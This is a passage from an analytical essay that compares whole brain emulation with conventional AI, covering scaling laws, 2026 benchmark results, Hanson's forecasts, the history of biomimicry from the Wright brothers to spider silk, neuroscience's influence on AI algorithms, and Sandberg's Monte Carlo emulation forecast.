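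His defenders could reply that the complexity came from people, since human writing records the output of a vast number of brains. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, which plays much the same part as the scan in an emulation. This is a good point, and it helps explain why AI learned to write essays before folding laundry, which nobody had recorded in the same detail. But it doesn't support the claim about knowledge, because people had already written the text and collecting it took no new science.

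Because the models learned from text, language came first, and they write jokes and love poems on request. This also contradicts a prediction that Hanson attributed to enthusiasts for fast AI, that AIs would drop language, laughter, art and most other distinctively human things as useless.

Comparing the size of the two recipes is of limited use. The rough human parts list of 3.3 million numbers would take about 13 megabytes. A leading company's training code is far longer than nanoGPT and could be about that size, but no company has published it. The bigger difference, which Smigrodzki described, is that programmers can test a change far faster than biologists can.

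### The genome as a recipe

Evolution also relied on a compact recipe, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Suppose a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the target of one synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete list would need:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Even if all of it described wiring, it would be about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain. It can only hold rules for growing a brain, a limit Zador called the genomic bottleneck. By contrast, the worm's 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses take only about 63,000 bits to describe, which fit easily into its genome.

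Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, so Zador thought that most of their abilities come from wiring rules tuned by evolution, with learning filling in the rest. On this view, training a network from random weights has to substitute for both evolution and childhood learning. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether compact rules could encode skills. They compressed the weights of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, and networks rebuilt from the compressed rules performed nearly as well as the originals on some tasks before any further training.

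The main reply is that a genome does nothing by itself. The biologist PZ Myers made this point in 2010, when Kurzweil used a similar argument. A genome needs a living egg to read it, then cells that push, pull and signal to one another, then a body with senses. Much of a brain's structure comes from these interactions, so the length of the genome isn't the length of a full description of the brain.

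Myers is right, and the same is true of a training program, which does nothing without chips, software libraries and text. Both recipes are short only if the machinery to carry them out already exists. Engineers have the chips and the text, but nobody can simulate an embryo growing a brain. A short recipe can also be hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the one for the brain.

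### Algorithms, computing power and data

How much of AI's progress came from better ideas, and how much from bigger computers? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining results from 38 tests. They then fitted this equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability (not the cell models that shared this letter earlier), F is the number of operations used to train it, and b is the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models. Meta had trained the models in each family at several sizes with the same recipe, so differences within a family should come from computing alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of:

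e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year

Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year in total, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better recipes would explain a little over half of that gain, and the rest implies that computing grew about 4.5-fold a year. But the uncertainty is huge because the estimate of k is based on three model families from one company. Depending on the family, the annual saving could range from nothing to 50-fold.

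Ho and colleagues count better training data as part of the recipe, so their figures can't separate data from algorithms. A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 separates the amount of data from the size of the network, for a fixed method:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of weights, T is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, later found mistakes in the fitted numbers. With both the original and corrected numbers, doubling the weights shrinks the second term by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens shrinks the third by about as much. A company that increases only the weights or only the tokens soon gains very little. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the text.

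The contributions of ideas and computing are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method gives a 1.1-fold saving in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a 4-fold saving in one of 10²⁵. If computers had stopped improving before the larger run was possible, such a method would have seemed hardly worth using.

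Kaplan's article emphasizes ideas more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. He credits rapid algorithmic progress for this. But according to 凤凰网, he also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. So computing power also helps produce better algorithms.

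Kaplan's figures also show how much a model can improve without better pretraining. AECI is Anthropic's internal score for general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

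OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They predict text little or no better than GPT-4o, but reinforcement learning made them much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

### What AI can do in late 2026

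OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By then the model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, it completed 72.6% of the tasks and took about 40 minutes on each.

The non-profit METR measures the length of the tasks AI can handle by how long they take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. Leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and that length doubles about every 3.6 months.

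The rate at which task lengths double is more reliable than the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A task estimated at five days might really take two days or eleven.

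Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this from the reinforcement learning rule, which needs a reward r_k for every answer and works badly if the reward is vague or arrives months later.

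Ordinary office work gives similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he found the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

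One training recipe has produced AI systems that are skilled at mathematics and programming, but it hasn't yet produced one that can do most jobs dependably. Its success in both fields is strong evidence against Hanson's expectation that people would need to build each skill separately. It is still unclear whether the remaining skills will come from the same recipe or need new ideas.

### Where AI still differs from people

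Language models need far more data than people do. By their early teens, children have heard or read something like 100 million words, about a hundred-thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because children also learn by seeing and touching, and because evolution prepared their brains. But the gap remains a practical problem in fields with few examples. In the November 2026 interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo named data inefficiency among the limitations of current systems, though he expects it to disappear quickly once AI automates AI research.

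A trained model can learn some new things quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests a program on unfamiliar games without telling it the rules, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Training on trillions of tokens seems to have taught the model to learn a new game from a little experience.

A model usually doesn't retain what it learns this way. Companies normally keep a model's weights fixed between releases, so a deployed model resembles the fly models with unchanging synapses. The conversation so far is part of the state x, and w never changes. A model can keep notes in a file and read them the next day, much as Henry Molaison could have kept a diary, but practice one day doesn't make it more skilled the next unless engineers train it again. Kokotajlo described AIs that learn flexibly and quickly from all sorts of experience as something still to come.

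AI's physical skills lag further behind. In the same interview, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Most adults can do this without special training. An emulation might have an advantage here because it would have the motor skills of the person it copied, provided its virtual or robotic body was similar enough to the person's own to use them.

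### Hanson's estimate of AI progress

Hanson once tried to measure how fast AI was advancing. In 2012, Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his own area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years, he asked other researchers with long careers about their own subfields:

| Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years |
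|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 5% |
| Knowledge representation | 10% |
| Natural language processing | 20% (a later answer gave 10%) |
| Robotic grasping | Less than 1% |
| Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level |

Dividing 20 years by the fraction of the distance to human level covered in that time gives the total time needed, which is 400 years at 5% and 200 years at 10%. Hanson therefore wrote in *The Age of Em* that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level.

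Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on whom one asks. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated Hanson's roughly 15 responses to a median date of 2392. The same method gave 2056 for a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, and 2162 for the eight people in that survey with at least 20 years in their field. Veterans may have reported slower progress because their twenty years included a long stretch before the recent advances, and 67% of the 2016 respondents said progress in their subfield was speeding up.

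Even modest acceleration makes a constant-pace extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in twenty years, with its speed doubling every five. The rest would take about 21 years if the doubling continued, rather than the 380 years implied by the average pace so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Most forecasters did not expect it. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI researchers had both expected too little progress.

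The survey also assumed that each subfield progresses separately. Language models proved this wrong, because one training method improved translation, question answering, analogies and programming together. Robotic grasping gained less, so Hanson's approach may have been less misleading there.

Hanson later gave shorter estimates, at least in conversation. The show notes for his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution include the heading "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years", though a heading doesn't show how firmly he held the view. According to another heading, chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of how AI will perform in the economy, which fits the results from Hong and Naam. The notes describe him as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, so the interview probably predates the first reasoning models and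 can't show whether they changed his mind.

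## How technologies modelled on living things have fared

People who argue about emulation and AI often bring up flight. Schons, for example, compares language models to aircraft, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and muscles. The comparison suggests that engineers do better by ignoring biology, but they have used living things in several ways, with different results.

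| Kind of borrowing | What engineers take | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing a principle | An idea about how something works, which they rebuild in any convenient material | The principle |
| Copying a structure | The arrangement of the parts | The arrangement, and which details matter |
| Using the biological part | The component itself | How to get it and control it |

The international standard for biomimetics covers only technologies that borrow principles from living things. As *Innovative Bionics Product Life-Cycle Management Methodology Framework with Built-In Reverse Biomimetics* explains, engineers must analyse what a biological system does, turn that into an abstract model and apply the model to a practical problem. A technology can resemble an organism without borrowing from it. Reinforced concrete resembles the fibres in a plant stem, but it doesn't qualify because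 its inventors didn't know how stems were built.

Brain emulation copies the brain's structure, while ordinary AI needs at most a principle of how the brain works. An emulation's builders would replace tissue with software and might simplify the cells, but they would have to keep the wiring of one particular brain.

### What the first aircraft took from birds

A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft that separated these jobs, with a fixed wing for lift and paddles for thrust. Most successful later designs followed this plan.

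The French engineer Clément Ader studied bats and built the *Éole*, a steam-powered machine with folding, ribbed wings like a bat's. In October 1890 it flew about 50 metres, roughly 20 centimetres off the ground, with no effective means of control. The French army paid for a successor on the same pattern, then withdrew its support after failed trials in 1897. Ader had copied the shape of a bat's wings but used a propeller instead of flapping them, and he had no good substitute for the constant wing adjustments a bat makes to keep its balance.

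Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, watched storks and in 1889 published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. He also measured lift with a rotating arm, found that a slightly curved surface gives much more of it than a flat one, and drew up tables of the forces at different angles. He then made about 2,000 glides. According to the Library of Congress exhibition *The Wrights*, he was the first to show that air could support a man in flight. But he steered by swinging his body, and in 1896 he died after a gust upset his glider.

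Lilienthal's death drew Wilbur and Orville Wright to the study of flight. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899* quotes Wilbur as saying that the only serious books they found were Étienne-Jules Marey's, which were about birds. In May 1900 Wilbur told the glider enthusiast Octave Chanute that he had learned from buzzards that when a gust tips them over, they roll level again by twisting one wing tip up and the other down. The brothers copied this in their aircraft by using cables to warp the wings.

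The idea may not have come from buzzards. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how its origin became an issue in the Wrights' patent dispute with Glenn Curtiss. Wilbur had credited the birds in 1900, long before the lawsuit, so he probably didn't invent the story for the court. But he also said that he saw how to warp a wing while twisting a cardboard box in his bicycle shop. In 1941 Orville wrote that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. By his account, they worked out a principle and then watched to see whether birds used it. He compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, whose movements make sense only to someone who already knows what to look for.

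The Wrights didn't use all of Wilbur's other observations. In *Observations on Soaring*, his notes from September 1900, he described how a buzzard lowers its wings to bring its nose down after a gust tilts it upwards. The Wrights' gliders instead used a small movable surface in front of the pilot.

### What the wind tunnel added

The brothers' 1901 glider was the largest anyone had flown, and it produced only a third of the lift they expected from Lilienthal's data, according to NASA. They had used the standard formula, which U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives as:

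L = C × K × S × V²

L is the lift, S the wing area and V the speed. C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and the Wrights took it from Lilienthal's tables. K is a constant for air pressure. The engineer John Smeaton had put K at 0.005 while designing windmills in the 18th century.

*Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, describes how the Wright brothers first mounted a flat plate and a small curved wing on a horizontal bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle, and rode around Dayton. By Lilienthal's figures, the forces should have balanced and kept the wheel still, but it turned. The brothers then built a wind tunnel 16 inches square. In autumn 1901 they tried about 200 small wings in it and chose 38 for careful tests at many angles. According to NASA, they changed one feature at a time in these tests, and by the end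 of the year they had the best wing data in the world.

The Wright brothers were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. The error was in Smeaton's constant, which was nearer 0.0033 than the 0.005 they had used. Correcting it reduced the predicted lift by a third, but the glider had produced only a third of the original prediction. The rest of the shortfall must have come mostly from the wings. The brothers had applied Lilienthal's numbers to wings of different proportions, and the curve he used was inefficient. Their 1902 glider had longer, narrower wings, with the highest point of the curve closer to the front. Orville later wrote, in a letter held by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, that "laboratory work" had made their first powered aircraft possible.

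Nobody could have found these numbers by watching buzzards. The wind tunnel also let the Wrights test a new wing in minutes without risking their lives. Smigrodzki says programmers have the same advantage over biologists.

Size explains why engineers had to abandon so much of the bird's design. If a bird becomes ten times longer without changing shape, its weight rises a thousandfold but its wing area only a hundredfold. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of speed, so the larger bird must fly about 3.2 times as fast to stay up. *Against Biomimicry*, a summary of a book by the biologist Steven Vogel, says propellers and jets suit these higher speeds better than flapping does. A person did eventually fly by flapping in 2010, when a Canadian student pedalled *Snowbird*, an aircraft with a 32-metre wingspan, for 19 seconds after a car had towed it into the air.

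Engineers also abandoned wing warping within about a decade. The hinged flaps that replaced it, called ailerons, still work by increasing lift on one side and reducing it on the other.

### How often copying nature has worked

Vogel made the case against close copying in *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998), and summarised it in a 2002 lecture, published the next year as *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* In the lecture, he says close imitation "has had no glorious history" and lists useful inventions with no large-scale counterpart in nature, including wheels on axles, metal tools, woven cloth, balloons and heat engines. He also explains that evolution misses good designs because it can't plan ahead, changes things only in small steps, and can hardly ever move an invention from one line of descent to another. These limits are further reasons to doubt that evolution would have found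 a simple design for a mind, as Hanson supposes.

Vogel argues that organisms are worth studying because they solve problems differently from engineers, for example by bending in a storm instead of resisting it. His examples are persuasive, but he chose them himself and didn't count attempts to copy nature.

In a 2006 paper, *Biomimetics: its practice and theory*, Julian Vincent and colleagues tried to measure how much biological and engineering solutions differ. They used TRIZ, a Russian system that treats an invention as a way to resolve a conflict, such as the need to make something stronger without making it heavier. They sorted solutions by what each one changes: substance, structure, energy, information, space or time. Biological and engineering solutions to the same conflict matched only 12% of the time. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports that engineers changed the use of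 energy in about 60% of cases and organisms did so in about 5%. To get a new property, an engineer might heat a material or switch to another one, whereas animals build tendon, skin and much of bone by arranging the same protein, collagen, in different ways.

The 12% figure depends on how the researchers sorted the solutions, and finer categories would lower it. It also doesn't measure how often copying nature succeeds. Engineers could take such a small overlap as a warning against copying it or as a sign that nature has many ideas they haven't tried.

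Velcro is the usual example of success. *Biomimetics*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book by Brian Clegg, describes how the Swiss engineer George de Mestral got the idea from burrs stuck to his dog's fur. He copied the hooks in nylon and spent years working out how to manufacture them. The hooks were the burr's only relevant feature, and he could see them with a microscope.

More complicated structures can also be worth copying. Engineers can base an endoscope for looking inside the skull on a wood wasp's egg-laying tube, with little change to the design, according to *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs* (Vincent, 2023). The tube's interlocking shafts slide past one another, each gripping the wood while another advances, so the wasp can drill without pushing hard. This works in the endoscope because the wasp and the surgeon have much the same problem, and the mechanism has few moving parts.

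Artificial spider silk has taken much longer. Enthusiasts say silk is five times as strong as steel and five times as impact-resistant as Kevlar. Vogel gives these typical values:

| Material | Stiffness (gigapascals) | Strength (gigapascals) | Energy absorbed before breaking (joules per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevlar | 130 | 3.6 | 30,000 |
| Steel | 200 | 2.0 | 150 |
| Spider silk | 10 | 2.0 | 160,000 |

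Silk is no stronger than steel of the same thickness, but it is stronger by weight because steel is about six times as dense. Silk also absorbs more energy than Kevlar by weight, mainly because it stretches. This stretchiness is ideal for catching flies but bad for many other uses. Zimmer (1998), in a review of Vogel's book for *Discover*, notes that silk heats up as it stretches, so a thick parachute cord made of it might snap.

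Biologists have known much of the sequence of silk proteins since the 1990s, but a spider also controls the acidity, salt and tension as it turns the liquid protein into a thread. The Canadian company Nexia put silk genes into goats, which then made the protein in their milk. The company went bankrupt in 2009. In 2015 the Japanese company Spiber showed a jacket made with protein from microbes. Real spider silk shrinks when it gets wet, so Spiber redesigned the protein before selling a small number of jackets in 2019. Vogel had similarly advised engineers in his lecture to make a "pseudosilk" suited to their own methods.

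Books on biomimicry repeat the same few successes and rarely mention failed attempts. No one has counted the attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Twenty successes would be a 50% success rate if engineers had made 40 attempts, and 0.5% if they had made 4,000. Some of the famous stories are also partly wrong. The architect Mick Pearce designed the Eastgate Centre in Harare, which opened in 1996, to cool itself as termite mounds were thought to do. In 2008 J. Scott Turner and Rupert Soar reported that the mounds don't regulate their temperature that way. The building still works because its design follows the physics of air and heat.

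### Using the biological part

Engineers have had more consistent success using substances that living things make. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, now remove stains in washing powder and turn maize starch into syrup. Laboratories copy DNA with an enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. Clegg's book also describes a concrete containing bacteria that fill its cracks with calcium carbonate.

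CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, began as a bacterial defence against viruses. Bacteria keep short pieces of viral DNA and make RNA copies of them, which guide a cutting enzyme called Cas9 to matching DNA. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues combined the two RNA molecules Cas9 needs into one and showed that changing its sequence changes where the enzyme cuts. Within a year other groups were using it to edit human cells, and in 2023 British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. The scientists had to understand how to direct Cas9 to the right DNA, but they didn't have to design the enzyme because bacteria already made it.

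A few researchers apply the same approach to brains. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* reviews work on computing with living neurons, including organoids, which are small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish got better at a simple version of the video game *Pong*. This work needs no cell model because it uses living cells. But nobody can save such a culture to a disk or run it at a thousand times its natural speed, and those abilities are two of the main reasons for wanting an emulation.

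### From model neurons to image recognition

AI has mostly borrowed principles from the brain, and very loosely. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a switch that turns on when its inputs reach a threshold. A switch with two inputs turns on only when both are on if its threshold is 2, or when at least one is on if its threshold is 1. Networks of such switches can carry out any logical operation. The theory came partly from outside biology, since Alan Turing's work on computation had inspired them, according to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* (2023).

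In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, which gives each input a weight and learns from its mistakes:

Δw = η (t − y) x

Here x is the input, y the perceptron's answer, t the right answer and η the step size. If the answer is right, nothing changes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicised the fact that a single layer of these units cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single branch of the human dendrites that Gidon and colleagues studied can do this, but engineers had solved the problem decades earlier by adding more layers of simple units, without needing a better model of the cell.

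Training a neural network with several layers requires backpropagation, which psychologists and computer scientists developed together. The method comes from calculus, and researchers long doubted that brains could use it. A synapse seems to respond to what happens near it, whereas backpropagation adjusts each weight according to errors many layers away.

Computer vision is the strongest example of AI borrowing directly from the brain. Hubel and Wiesel found "simple" cells, which respond to an edge in one place, and "complex" cells, which still respond if the edge shifts slightly. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternates layers of units modelled on the two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits. These networks, called convolutional networks, came to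 dominate image recognition after 2012.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter everywhere in an image, as if every cell in a layer were a shifted copy of its neighbour. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman (2024) points out in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradicted this. The cells they recorded from responded to areas of the cat's view that varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees in size. They later found that these areas get larger away from the centre of gaze.

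Sharing one filter across the whole image was biologically inaccurate but very useful, because it greatly reduced the number of weights. A 5 by 5 filter that detects one feature fits in 96 × 96 positions on an image of 100 by 100 pixels. A separate filter for each position would need 230,400 weights, while a shared filter needs only 25. A more faithful copy of the cat's cortex would have been much harder to train on the computers of 1989.

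### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning has a similar history. One of its main methods, temporal-difference learning, adjusts a prediction as soon as a better one becomes available, without waiting for the final outcome. Let V(s) be the reward a program expects from situation s onwards. When it moves to situation s′ and receives reward r, it calculates the error δ and updates its prediction:

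δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

α sets the speed of learning, and a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a bell always comes just before a drop of juice worth 1, with α at 0.5 and γ at 1. The first drop is a complete surprise, so the error δ is 1 and the bell's value rises to 0.5. On the next two trials the error falls to 0.5 and then 0.25, and the value rises to 0.75 and then 0.875. Eventually the juice causes no error, because the bell predicts it. The bell arrives without warning, so it now causes the error. If the juice then fails to come, δ is −1.

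Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave almost exactly like δ, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. After training, they fire instead at the signal that predicts the juice, and they briefly stop firing if the juice doesn't arrive. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made this connection in 1997. Richard Sutton had published the general form of temporal-difference learning in 1988, so the algorithm can't have come from the dopamine findings.

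Temporal-difference learning owes something to research on animal behaviour. If a bell predicts food and a light predicts the bell, animals can learn to associate the light with food, even if the two never occur together. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, say this effect was particularly relevant to the development of temporal-difference methods. Gershman replies that Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote about animal learning in 1981 and 1990 using largely the same data, but only the later paper, written after they had worked out the engineering problem, contains the algorithm. This shows that the data weren't enough to produce the algorithm, but the puzzle of animal learning may still have led them to look for it.

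### Do transformers owe anything to neuroscience?

Transformers rely on an operation called attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant every earlier token is, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses these as weights to average information from those tokens. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) say attention mechanisms in the brain "loosely inspired" such networks.

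The link between attention in AI models and attention in the brain looks weak. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced this kind of attention for machine translation in 2014 with two colleagues, has said the idea came from translation exercises at school, during which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. So the inspiration was his experience of translating rather than any finding about neurons. His co-author Yoshua Bengio suggested the name. Some image-recognition programs of the time did borrow from research on vision, taking a series of glimpses as an eye does, but a transformer weighs thousands of tokens at once.

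*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* is sympathetic to brain-inspired AI but states that nobody derived transformer attention from brain circuits. The engineers who introduced the transformer in 2017 wanted a network that could process all the words of a text in parallel, which suits graphics chips. They therefore gave up recurrence, the loops by which a network feeds its earlier activity back into itself. Zador and colleagues criticise large language models for lacking recurrence, which is found throughout the brain. Transformers take their layers of simple weighted units from the work of the 1940s and 1950s, and probably little else from neuroscience.

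### How large the debt is

Zador and colleagues call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Their article is an appeal for research funding, which gives them a reason to emphasise neuroscience's contribution. But its 27 signatories include LeCun and Bengio, who built some of the technology and should know where their ideas came from.

Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind, whose program learned Atari games in 2015 partly by storing past experiences and learning from them again. He and his colleagues say theories of how the hippocampus replays memories directly inspired this method. Long-Ji Lin had described the method in 1992, three years before the best-known version of the replay theory, though DeepMind's researchers may well have had the hippocampus in mind.

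A better example is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. When a network learns a second task, it tends to overwrite the first. Biologists had found that some synapses grow after learning and then become harder to change, which seems to protect the memory. The algorithm imitates this by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, w_i* is a weight's value after the first task, F_i is how much the first task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Each important weight behaves as if a spring held it in place. Here the brain finding did come first, and it supplied the idea that important connections should resist change, though not the formula.

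Hassabis and Gershman disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hassabis and colleagues accept that engineers have rarely got a complete solution from neuroscience, and they call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". They distinguish their approach from the Blue Brain Project's attempt to reproduce circuits in detail. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2024) argues that AI researchers have to settle for high-level principles because experimenters can observe and control so little of the brain.

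Gershman agrees that the borrowing has to be loose, but says this risks making the word "inspiration" meaningless. Researchers can't tell which details of a brain matter unless they already have a theory of the computation, and he argues that such theories have usually come from outside biology. Orville Wright made a similar point about birds. Gershman suggests looking for convergence instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists later find it in the brain, as happened with dopamine, that is a good sign for the algorithm.

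Gershman has the stronger case on the history, at least for specific algorithms. Neuroscience deserves more credit for the general idea that networks of simple units could learn, an idea that many AI researchers dismissed for decades. It is hard to say how long engineers would have taken to reach it without brains as an example.

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes adding three more features of brains to AI models: actions, knowledge built from reusable parts, and memory for particular events. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, argues that neuroscientists should check whether principles that work in AI, such as attention, also operate in the brain. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, warns neuroscientists not to mistake a network that fits brain data for an explanation of how the brain works.

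Neuromorphic chips copy the brain more closely than ordinary computer chips do, using circuits that communicate by spikes, as neurons do. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million model neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. Saving energy is worthwhile because training AI models takes so much of it. Zador and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. Yet companies still train their models on graphics chips. Gershman argues that this is because the non-biological options are more convenient and effective, though they usually use more energy. When Harvard set up an institute for research on intelligence, he suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb so that researchers would have to learn from the brain, but the directors didn't take his advice.

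### Copying for use and copying for fidelity

These cases give some reason to expect ordinary AI to do human-level work before emulation does. When engineers wanted a result, such as flight or image recognition, they usually did better by borrowing a principle from the living thing and dropping the rest. Copying a structure worked when it had few relevant parts, as in the wasp's tube, and a brain has far more. But the sample is small and not random, and aircraft designers never faced a task as varied as everything people do.

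The cases are much weaker evidence about whether emulation is possible, because almost none of the engineers wanted a faithful copy. An aircraft succeeds if it carries passengers, even though it can't reproduce or perch as a bird does. For someone who wants to preserve a person's memories, discarding the brain's details would defeat the purpose.

Synthetic genomes are a closer precedent. In 2010 Craig Venter's institute built a copy of a bacterium's genome, just over a million letters long, from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, which grew and divided under the new genome's control. In 2016 the team cut the genome down to 473 genes and still did not know what 149 of them did. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that a copy can work even if its makers don't understand it. But the copy had to be very accurate. One missing letter in an essential gene held up the first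 project for weeks. Venter's team also had a living cell to read the genome, so the copy relied on a great many biological parts that the team did not have to make.

An emulation has to reproduce in software what a living cell does by itself, and a model of a bacterium shows how much work that adds. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford published a computer model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. Because the genome alone wasn't enough to simulate the cell, they had to write 28 separate models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, using more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications.

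## Costs, forecasts and how each route speeds the other

A model of a human brain will need far more measurements than a model of a bacterium. To forecast when someone might build one, researchers usually list the technologies required, estimate when each will be ready, and take the latest date. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) uses four: a scan, a model made from it, a computer to run the model, and a simulated body and surroundings.

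### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put numbers on this method. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, over and over, and counts how often each result comes up. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, generated 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one, the program drew:

1. the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, which gives the computing power required, C;
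2. the budget for the computer, B, anywhere from a million to a billion dollars;
3. a curve M(t) for how much computing power a dollar buys in year t, fitted to past data and eventually levelling off;
4. the year serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at some point in the next 30 years;
5. the time scanning then takes, about ten years, give or take ten;
6. the time neuroscientists take to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, counted from the same start but with a spread of 30 years.

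The hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C, and emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

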